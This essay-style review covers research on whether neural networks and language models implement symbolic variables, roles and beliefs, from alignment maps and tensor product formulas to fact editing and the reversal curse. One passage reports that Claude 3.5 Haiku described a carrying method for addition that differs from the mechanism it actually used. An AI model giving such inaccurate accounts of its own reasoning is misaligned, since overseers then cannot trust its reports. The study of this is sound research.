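So far we have assumed that the sum is stored in a place of its own. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that researchers usually consider this too strong an assumption for deep networks. Suppose S is the sum of the first two numbers, z is the third, and two units hold S + 2z and 2S − z. Their values are (9, 3) for 1+2+3 and (21, 12) for 4+5+6. The output layer adds three times the first unit to the second and divides by 5, which gives the correct answers, 6 and 15. If we copy only the first unit from the 4+5+6 run into the 1+2+3 run, the output is 13.2. If we copy only the second, it is 7.8.

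We can get the expected result by converting the two activities into S and z, swapping S, and converting back. With S = 9 and z = 3, the activities are (15, 15) and the network outputs 12. The conversion is called an alignment map, and in this example it rotates and rescales the plane.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns one. Training adjusts the rotation until swaps change the network's answers as the algorithm predicts, and researchers then measure the accuracy on pairs they held back. As with probes, a map trained on the task may end up doing the task itself.

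### How a flexible map can pass the test

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task then passes the test perfectly on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
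- Different inputs always lead to different states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

For example, no other input leads to the network's state for 4+5+6, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from that state, add 4 and 5 itself, and output 9 even if the network never computed that sum. After the swap, the map only has to convert the new values into a state from which the network will answer 12, and the third condition guarantees that such a state exists. The map has therefore done the addition, just as the labels did the testing for primes in Chalmers's example.

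*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to Putnam and Searle. Philosophers had assumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would block arguments like theirs. Interchange interventions satisfy both requirements but rule out almost nothing if the map is unrestricted.

Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used short texts, such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested stores only whether the person giving the object was named first or second. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

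Other results were less damaging. The map's accuracy was low when the test texts used names it had not seen in training. On an equality task, even a flexible map stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item and then works out the rest in one step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity, but it still shows that a learnable map does not fit everything. Linear maps came close to 100% on the mango task only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

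The theorem therefore shows that a high score alone doesn't establish that a network implements an algorithm. It does much less to undermine a high score that a simple map achieves on new material. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, while an unrestricted map makes the test uninformative. Sutter and colleagues prefer linear maps but say they can't formally justify the preference.

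Allowing only linear maps is at least partly justified. A unit in the next layer can read a linear code in one step, so a linear map does little that the network could not easily do itself. But a network with many layers left could decode something more complicated. In 1996, Chalmers similarly suggested requiring one uniform mechanism behind each step of a computation, instead of a patchwork of special cases. He couldn't say exactly what counts as uniform, and it is still hard to say how simple a map should be.

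### More than one right answer

Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique result. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several alignment maps can link the same network to the same algorithm. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

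It is sometimes harmless for more than one description to fit a network. A computer can run several programs at once, and Chalmers sees no problem in a system's implementing more than one computation, so long as it does not implement all of them. Two descriptions of an adding network may also differ only in detail. They are a problem when they conflict, for instance if "adds the first two numbers first" and "adds the last two numbers first" fit the same layer equally well. More varied swaps may then distinguish them, as the state from 4+6+9 did.

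A swap can also work for the wrong reason. Sutter and colleagues cite a finding by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that changing part of a state can alter a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature researchers were looking for. Others reply that these misleading results may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that they depend on how one defines causation. Checking that the inserted states resemble ones the network normally reaches would reduce this concern.

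### What would make the procedure symbolic

A symbol system has to reuse its parts in different roles. Storing an intermediate variable, such as the sum of two numbers on the way to an answer, is not enough, because a mechanical cash register does that too. Researchers can test for reuse with another swap. They take the representation of "cats" from a sentence where cats are the subject and insert it as the object of another sentence. The network passes if it then treats the cats as the ones being chased.

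A convincing demonstration that a network carries out a symbolic procedure should include:

1. **A prediction made in advance.** The researchers name the algorithm, its variables and the answer it gives after each swap.
2. **Swaps that matter.** The algorithm predicts a changed answer, and rival algorithms predict different ones.
3. **A simple map.** The researchers report what kind of map they used and how much of the state it swaps.
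4. **New material.** The test uses words, numbers and combinations that the map did not see in training, as when McCoy and colleagues test "scientist" as a subject after training their analysis only on sentences where it has other roles.
5. **An untrained network.** The same procedure scores much lower on a copy with random weights.
6. **Reuse across roles.** A part taken from one position works in another.
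7. **An account of the failures.** The researchers report which inputs break the rule and how often, since an exact implementation and a good approximation differ only there.

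## Variables and roles found inside language models

After reading that Alice is friendly and Bob is tall, a language model can identify who is tall, so it must somehow bind each adjective to the right person. In *How do language models bind entities in context?* (2024), Feng and Steinhardt found that models do this with something close to arbitrary ID tags, which someone searching for individual concepts would miss.

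### Tags that link a name to an attribute

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) describes how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which person. Given a text in which Alice is friendly and Bob is tall, the model adds the same vector, called a binding identifier, to its states for "Alice" and "friendly", and a different one to its states for "Bob" and "tall". The identifiers carry no information about the words. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks up Bob's identifier and retrieves the attribute with the same one.

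Addition is enough here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token:

Alice + i₁, friendly + i₁, Bob + i₂, tall + i₂.

Adding these four vectors into one would give the same total if Alice were tall and Bob were friendly. Binding identifiers therefore work when items are kept in different places, but a network that packs a whole sentence into one vector needs something more, such as Smolensky's method of multiplying words by roles.

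Feng and Steinhardt reported the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two open families, Pythia and LLaMA. Li and Webb looked for it in small networks trained from scratch on prompts like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time. They averaged a network's states over many prompts that asked about the first name, and did the same for the second. Then they subtracted one average from the network's state and added the other. The network then gave the other person's attribute in 100% of trials, even for names not used in the averages.

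An identifier records only that two items belong together. A model that follows a rule also has to represent each item's role, such as "subject".

### Heads that find and apply a pattern

Suppose a prompt contains "cup tree cup", then "moon salt moon", then the unfinished "door fish". Most people would add "door", because each complete example has the form ABA. If the examples were "cup tree tree" and "moon salt salt", the form would be ABB and the answer would be "fish". Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. If the words are chosen at random, a model can't rely on what it has learned about particular words.

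Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 2,000 such problems to Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. It got 95% right. They then looked for the attention heads responsible. Each layer of a transformer has many heads, and each head compares the vector at one position with those at earlier positions and copies in information from the best matches. Yang and colleagues describe three stages:

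1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work on the third item of each example. They find the earlier item that matches it, but copy in that item's position instead of its identity. The second "cup" and the second "moon" both end up marked as "same as the first item", which serves as the variable A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third item of each complete example, find A there, and predict that A comes next.
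3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that fills A in the unfinished example and output "door".

The last stage resembles what a computer program does when it uses a variable's name to fetch the value stored under it.

To test the first two stages, the researchers copied activity between two prompts designed so that neither the words nor the answer could explain the result. The first prompt has "cup tree cup" and ends with "door fish". The second has "tree cup cup" and ends with "fish door". The correct answer to both is "door". The third word is "cup" in both, but it is A in the first prompt and B in the second. If a head's output represents only the word "cup", copying it from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it represents the variable, the model should now apply the ABB rule to the first prompt and answer "fish", which is not the correct answer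 to either prompt.

Copying pushed the model towards "fish". The effect appeared in early layers at the third item of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers, the probability fell to zero only when almost no heads were left.

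This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it is less decisive than it sounds. The researchers scored each copy by how far it shifted the model's preference between the two answers, and a shift can be far too small to change the answer. They also averaged the scores over only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. Wessel reports effects on accuracy itself in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*. Copying activity between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Copies from the induction stage worked even between prompts that shared no tokens.

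The variables are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were most alike when the variable was the same, but they also carried some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates the three-stage procedure. They suggest that this information could explain why models reason differently about believable and unbelievable content, but did not test this.

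It is also hard to tell from only two rules how general these variables are. "A" could be an instruction to copy the first item of the unfinished example, and "B" to copy the second. Such an instruction works for any word, so it is more than an association between words. But a symbol system can also put A into new arrangements, such as AAB or BAA, and transferring activity between ABA and ABB prompts doesn't test whether the model can do this.

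A later version of the study covered 13 models from four families and added analogy problems with letters and words. The evidence was robust in every family except GPT-2, whose models did poorly on the task and rarely had abstraction heads. This fits the claim that the heads produce the ability to do the task.

### Replacing a network's states with a formula

Finding heads involves searching a model for the parts that matter to one task. McCoy and colleagues instead try to reproduce all the information in a network's states with a tensor product formula, using a method they call DISCOVER. They first choose the fillers and roles that they think a state contains. For a list of letters, the fillers are the letters and the roles might be "first", "second" and so on. The formula for the state is then

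E ≈ W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a filler vector, each r is a role vector, W mixes and resizes the result, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's actual states. The researchers then discard the network's own state for a new input, insert the formula's version, and let the rest of the network produce an answer.

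The formula could easily fail. With left-to-right roles, for example, it requires that

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z),

because Q and S cancel out and V takes first place. Nothing forces a network's states to obey such equations.

They began with ten small recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters, and tried five kinds of role.

| Kind of role | Role of M in the list Q, M, Z, C | Result when the formula replaced the network's states |
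|---|---|---|
| Position from both ends | Second from the left and third from the right | At least 99.98% correct in all ten networks |
| Position from the right | Third from the right | Nearly as good |
| Position from the left | Second from the left | Poor |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | Worse than position from both ends |
| No role | Present | Poor |

Position from the right matters most in a network that reverses lists, as expected. The number of adjustable values alone doesn't explain the result, since the "neighbours" scheme had 729 roles and position from both ends had only 21. The formula with positions from both ends averaged at least 97.3% across four network designs and three tasks. The formula without roles also worked fairly well for sorting letters alphabetically, where their original order is irrelevant. So these networks seem to encode order mainly when the task requires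 it.

### Seven language models

A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so it is less obvious which one should represent a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues first used the vector at the final period, which can contain information from everything before it. They studied seven open models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding list or sentence from the period's vector alone.

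The reconstructions were always perfect for simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet". They were typically above 85% correct for lists of three to five nouns, and above 50% for longer sentences with varied grammar, where one wrong word counted as failure. When the researchers replaced the period's vector with the one given by the formula, the same reconstruction networks did about as well on lists and were still perfect on the simple sentences.

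For the longer sentences, the best roles were again word positions counted from both ends of the sentence. They clearly beat grammatical roles such as "adjective describing the subject", even when the reconstruction network had to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence. So the structure in the vector for the period is more like a numbered list of words than a linguist's syntax tree. Such a list can distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", but it captures much less structure than a grammar does.

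This experiment also can't show that the models use the structure, because the reconstruction network wasn't part of them. The researchers therefore tested one model's own answers.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

They gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks: solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, judging syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or questions. The model got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives, and more than 96% on each of the other four tasks.

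This time the formula replaced the states of every token in the problem, in all 25 layers. McCoy and colleagues wrote a parser for each task to assign the roles, with labels such as "second element of the list *y*" or "object noun". They assumed that each token's state encodes that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the state at "helped" would include "spy" as the subject noun, with its role defined relative to the verb.

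GPT-OSS did almost as well with the formula's states as with its own. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. A simpler formula, in which each token's state encoded only that token, did worse on every task, so the states seem to combine several items.

The parser is the main reason for caution. The researchers chose the formula's roles, and a formula with more roles than the model needs can still succeed. If a model records only position from the left, for instance, a formula with positions from both ends will fit it perfectly. McCoy and colleagues accept this. They claim only that some role-and-filler formula fits, not that it has exactly the roles GPT-OSS uses. Equal scores could also hide different mistakes, which hardly matters where GPT-OSS is nearly perfect but could matter for syllogisms, where it gets about a quarter wrong.

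The result also concerns how the model stores a problem more than how it solves one. The formula adds a separate contribution for each item, so it can represent −6 and 3, but it has no term for a product computed from both. After the problem ends, GPT-OSS still has to compute the answer from those stored items. McCoy and colleagues leave open how networks build these representations and how later parts of the network process them.

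### Editing one part of a representation

If a state is a sum of contributions, it should be possible to remove one and put in another:

state(Q M Z) − (Z in third place) + (U in third place) = state(Q M U).

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. In an example of one kind, the model is given the problem −2 + 3 × −4, whose correct answer is −14. Changing the 3 to an 8 inside the model should make it answer −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time.

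Other edits kept the item and changed its role. For example, an edit could make GPT-OSS respond to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Edits of this kind succeeded 98.0% of the time when they moved an adjective and 89.2% when they moved a whole prepositional phrase. These results address reuse across roles more directly than the ABA and ABB experiments, because the same filler vector for "polite" works in both positions.

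The researchers also checked whether the edits changed grammatical roles or only word order. Compare these two changes:

- "The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the *popular* librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the *popular* librarian."

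In both, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth, but its grammatical role changes differently. If the model tracked only word order, an edit made for one sentence should also work on the other. Edits worked on the matching kind of sentence 94–100% of the time. On the other kind, they worked at most 7% of the time for sentences with prepositional phrases, as here, but up to 61% of the time for sentences with relative clauses, such as "the miner who the professor stops". So the model clearly uses grammar, but in harder sentences it seems to mix up grammatical roles with word order.

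Changing an item usually required editing only the state of its own token. Changing a role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the states of other tokens. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's token and to spread information about structure across the sentence.

### Words in positions the formula has not seen

The formula could fit a network well even if the network has no reusable parts, because it could learn unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" separately. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks whose codes they built themselves, one from tensor products and the other from an unrelated random vector for each pair. The formula fitted both networks on the pairs used to train it, but on new pairs it succeeded only for the tensor product network.

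They applied the same test to language models. They might, for example, leave out every sentence with "scientist" as the subject when training the formula, then use it to produce the states for such sentences. For comparison, they calculated the best possible score if roles and fillers did not combine systematically. In that case, if *n* words are in unfamiliar positions, the formula can place all the other words correctly but can only arrange these *n* words at random in the remaining places. There are *n*! arrangements, so it will be right 1/*n*! of the time, which is 50% for two words and about 17% for three.

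The table shows GPT-OSS's results on two unfamiliar pairs. The researchers used the same examples to choose the strength of a penalty that discourages the formula from learning each pair separately.

| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Predicting program output | 93% | 100% |
| Passives | 100% | 100% |
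| Present tense | 100% | 100% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% |

On separate test examples with more unfamiliar pairs, the formula again clearly beat the baseline on every task except arithmetic. The states at periods also did well. When all five words of a list were in unfamiliar positions, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, the formula reached 86–90% for the three models used to set the penalty. Without the penalty it scored zero, but the penalty can't create structure that isn't in the network, since the formula still failed on the network with random vectors.

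The formula's failure on arithmetic matters because arithmetic is a clear case of a symbolic task. If anything, the comparison overstates the formula's success there. When the two unfamiliar numbers are multiplied together, swapping them gives the same answer, so guessing their order should succeed more than half the time. One possible reason for the failure is that there are only ten digits and three positions for numbers, so a model can easily store a separate vector for each combination. Reusable parts would help it much more with thousands of nouns.

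These tests withhold pairs from the formula, but GPT-OSS itself has presumably seen nearly every common word in many positions. The tests therefore show that its learned states fit together systematically, but not that it would handle a word that had appeared only as a subject in its training data. McCoy and colleagues point out that other networks often fail at this. For example, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Training could shape the states for familiar combinations into a regular pattern without enabling the network to extend that pattern to new ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of how people deal with new combinations, and a regular pattern among familiar ones is only part of that explanation.

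### Why the authors call the structure approximate

McCoy and colleagues reject eliminativism because symbolic structure affects what the models do. They also reject implementationalism because the match is good but not exact, and they take the edits' 90.3% success rate as a sign of this.

That figure is weak evidence for limitivism. An edit can fail because the model departs from symbolic structure, but it can also fail because the vectors in the formula or the roles the researchers chose are slightly wrong. A model that implemented a symbol system exactly could therefore still score 90%.

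McCoy and colleagues also draw on the experiment with longer sentences. There, a network trained only on real states from GPT-OSS's middle layer reconstructed 71% of sentences correctly from those states, but 96% from the formula's imitations of them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real states contain a noisy version of the structure, and that the network learned to rely on this structure and so did better when the formula supplied a clean copy.

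This seems right, but the comparison somewhat favors the formula, which builds its vector from the actual words of the sentence and their positions and so restores any word that GPT-OSS's state has partly lost. The improvement therefore shows that the reconstruction network reads a code of roughly this form, and that GPT-OSS's version of it is imperfect. It doesn't show that the difference between the two is just noise. Some of what the formula leaves out may help GPT-OSS predict the next word, which is a different task from reciting the last sentence. McCoy and colleagues think such deviations may help networks combine strict structure with the fuzzier, statistical side of language.

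Another claim of limitivism is that networks would match symbol systems exactly in some limit. Researchers can't tell from one model at one stage of training whether the gap between the two is closing, so they need to vary the training and see how the gap changes.

### What makes networks develop variables

Li and Webb did this with the ABA and ABB task. They trained networks from scratch with the same design as the smallest GPT-2, on prompts with one complete example and one unfinished one. The networks developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B, but not the other two types of head. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually rotating their states from layer to layer so that the output layer could decode the right word.

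To measure how much a network relied on an abstract variable, Li and Webb averaged its states at the third item over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. They then swapped one average for the other in a new prompt and counted how often the network gave the answer the opposite rule required. More varied training made these swaps much more successful in most of the comparisons.

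| What they varied | Success of swaps with less variety | Success of swaps with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Share of tokens that always played the same role | Near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

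The first row is unsurprising, because networks that saw few prompts also failed the task. In the second row, each word always played the same role in training, such as "cup" as A and "tree" as B, so a network could succeed by learning which role each word plays, without comparing any words. These networks scored near the maximum on ordinary test prompts, even though swaps almost never worked. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, networks with a small vocabulary failed. They also measured the swaps in this row on reversed prompts, so some of the drop may come from the networks' general trouble with those prompts. The third row doesn't have this problem, because networks with 100 tokens and no fixed roles solved ordinary problems while swaps succeeded only 5% of the time.

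In the last row, the number of rules rises from two to ten, but the patterns also lengthen from three items to five, as in ABCBA, so the improvement could come from either change or both. Vocabulary size is also only a rough measure of variety. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, show mathematically that two training sets can use every token equally often and still differ in how well a model trained on them applies a rule to new tokens, depending on which examples share tokens.

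Transformers have features that look useful for handling variables, including a built-in way to compare tokens and the same weights at every position. Surprisingly, when Li and Webb removed these features one at a time, swaps still succeeded in 90–100% of cases. They then trained a plain multilayer network with no attention, which receives all the tokens side by side. Swaps succeeded 100% of the time in all five runs, though this network needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task.

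This counts against the idea that only special machinery for symbols can produce such behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the plain network has symbols. The swap changes a single choice between two rules, so it shows that the network represents this choice separately from the words. Li and Webb don't know how the plain network does the rest. The test also favoured the network, because the training set had five million prompts and 10,000 tokens, so each token would have appeared about 500 times in each position. The test therefore required only what Hadley calls weak systematicity. Marcus's network failed at copying because one digit never varied in training, but this training set had no comparable gap.

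### Shortcuts, size and arithmetic

With small vocabularies, the networks first learned a statistical shortcut. When Li and Webb kept training a network long after it had mastered the task, swaps eventually began to work. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, suggest one reason why a network can be slow to develop variables. Early in training, a model for program code directs nearly all its attention to common marks such as "=" and ";". How much each training step corrects the attention on a variable depends on how much attention the variable already gets, so a variable that gets almost none is slow to gain more. In their small model, attention moved to the variables quite suddenly, and accuracy rose with it.

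A larger network is not necessarily more symbolic. Li and Webb compared their usual network, which has 86 million weights, with one that has half a million, using a vocabulary of 50 tokens for both. When each network first mastered the task, swaps succeeded 96% of the time in the small one and never in the large one. The large network learned the task sooner, but it had enough capacity to learn it by a shortcut. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that a model with only two layers can learn an abstract pattern. GPT-2's lack of abstraction heads may therefore be due as much to its training as to its size.

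Ordinary training text is far more varied than the data in these experiments. That variety may push large models towards variables, but ordinary text also offers far more shortcuts. The findings about language models come from models with published weights, the largest of which has 70 billion weights. Outside researchers can't run the same experiments on the strongest models of 2026. The tasks are also narrow. Yang and colleagues' first experiments used a single prompt format, and McCoy and colleagues used fixed sentence patterns for most of their tests with unfamiliar pairs. Such tests can't establish whether a model would use the same mechanism on a reworded problem, and a model whose answers change with a misspelling might well switch to another mechanism.

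A language model can add correctly without using the procedure taught in school. To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, and adds the tens. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path through the network estimates the total, while a parallel path computes only the last digit. If the total is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolchild's method.

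In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced much of the arithmetic in several open models to individual units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. Each unit raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. Together, the units give the correct answer the highest score, although no single unit computes it.

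These accounts are compatible with the tensor product results, because a model can store a problem's numbers in clearly defined roles and then combine them by rough rules of thumb. They may also help explain why arithmetic was the exception in the test with unfamiliar pairs. If one set of units responds to a 3 in the first position and another set responds to a 3 in the second, the model has less need for a single representation of 3 that works in both.

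The parallel paths also resemble a symbolic procedure in some ways. The path for the last digit has to separate the units from the tens, and it treats 6 + 9 the same way in 36 + 59 as in 16 + 79. But the estimate of size has no counterpart in the schoolchild's method. Wrong answers could help distinguish the two methods. For 36 + 59, forgetting to carry gives 85, and so could an estimate that is too low. An estimate that is too high could give 105, which can't result from forgetting to carry.

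## Whether language models can count as knowing and reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the right answer to 36 + 59 and then describes a method it didn't use. You might say it knows the sum but not how it found it, or that it knows nothing. More detail about the mechanism won't settle this unless we also agree on what a belief or an inference is. Philosophers were already asking these questions about neural networks in 1990.

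### Where a network keeps a belief

We usually explain what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if certain connectionist models of human memory are right, there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches. They take no position on whether the models are right, and expect critics like Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument as a reason to reject the models.

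According to Ramsey and colleagues, everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own meaning and effects. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back, but Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether he used one belief, the other or both.

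To show how a network can lack such states, they trained one to judge 16 sentences, ten true, such as "dogs have fur", and six false, such as "fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four middle units and one output unit, so training adjusted only 73 numbers. The network learned to judge all 16 correctly. It also accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and no single difference amounted to the extra belief.

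Each sentence in these networks depends on many weights, which also help with other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether this belief contributed to a particular answer. They add that countless networks could store the same fact without sharing any feature of their units and weights that marks them all as believing it.

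One reply identifies the belief with a pattern of activity in the network. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) over the middle units, and other sentences produce other patterns. But a pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. Other critics identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so we can't say that the one about the hotel had an effect while the one about the train did not.

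They admitted that a network might store facts separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the addresses can delete that sentence alone. They thought critics had to show that networks store facts in a similar way, and conceded that this discovery would seriously undermine their argument.

### Changing one fact

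Facts can share weights and still be separable, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a unit scores whether an animal has fur by multiplying each of the two numbers in the animal's code by its own weight and adding the results. The code is (1, 0) for dogs, (0.6, 0.8) for cats and (0.8, 0.6) for wolves. We want to change the score for dogs from 1 to 0.

| Animal | Original weights (1, 0.5) | Smallest change, to (0, 0.5) | Change that protects cats, to (0, 1.25) |
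|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Wolves | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The smallest change also lowers the score for cats, because the codes for cats and dogs overlap. The other change alters both weights but leaves the score for cats the same. So even if two networks differ in many weights, it may still be possible to change one fact they store without changing the others.

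In general, let W be a layer's weights, k the code of the item we want to change, and v the output we want for it. We add

(v − Wk)uᵀ

to the weights, where u is any vector for which u·k = 1. The output for another item, with code k′, then shifts by (v − Wk)(u·k′). If the codes of all the stored items are linearly independent, we can choose u so that this shift is zero for every other item. The same condition allows a network to recover words exactly from a tensor product.

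The first network of Ramsey and colleagues can't meet this condition at its last layer, because it stores 16 sentences, and its four middle units and a constant allow at most five independent codes. Ramsey and colleagues may therefore be right about their own network, but if so, the reason is its size rather than its distributed memory. A language model has thousands of units in each layer, but it also stores far more facts, so we should expect editing one fact to disturb others somewhat.

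In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used a more refined version of this method to make such an edit, after which a GPT model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A person who came to believe this would also stop recommending the tower to visitors to Paris and would add it to a list of Roman landmarks. The formula doesn't guarantee either change. It shifts items whose codes resemble the edited item's code, whether or not the new fact is relevant to them. This may be reasonable for wolves, since dogs being hairless is some reason to expect wolves to be hairless too, but it would be a mistake for the edit to place the Louvre in Rome as well.

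An edit can therefore show that a fact is separable, as Henry's forgetting requires, but this does not show that the model reasons with the fact the way Clouseau reasons with his beliefs.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that had a single belief about who composed a piece of music should be able to use it to answer questions about either the composer or the piece. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this by training models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest version of GPT-3 supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training, it supplied the description from the name 50.0% of the time and never supplied the name from the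 description. It showed no sign of having partly learned the reverse, since it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

They also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they named the parents and asked for the famous children, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. But models without such training showed the same pattern.

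The models had the necessary logic, since GPT-4 can reverse a fact when the prompt contains it. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the order of the training text, and reports that models trained on both orders did about equally well in each. Training a model to predict "*Abyssal Melodies*" after "Uriah Hawthorne composed" does not require it to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" from the title.

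A model that fails to reverse a sentence has not always made a mistake. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". All dogs are animals, for example, but not all animals are dogs. A fair test needs a relation with a proper inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of".

These results date from 2023, but the problem still appears in small models with ordinary training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared three ways of training models: ordinary next-token prediction, filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, and reading a passage with hidden words and then predicting the complete passage from left to right. The table shows how often the models could reverse a fact they had seen in only one direction.

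| Test | Next-token prediction | Filling in hidden words | Hidden words, then the full passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The improvement depended on sometimes hiding the first item in a fact, so that the model had to predict it from the rest. When the researchers never hid that item, accuracy fell to zero on all three tests.

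Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. Their internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not tell the step from a fact to its reverse apart from some steps between different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear link could still exist. Their comparison also makes separate storage look somewhat more likely than it should, because they recorded each state just before the model answered. The model was about to name the first item in one case and the second in the other, so we would expect the states to differ even if both drew on a single stored fact.

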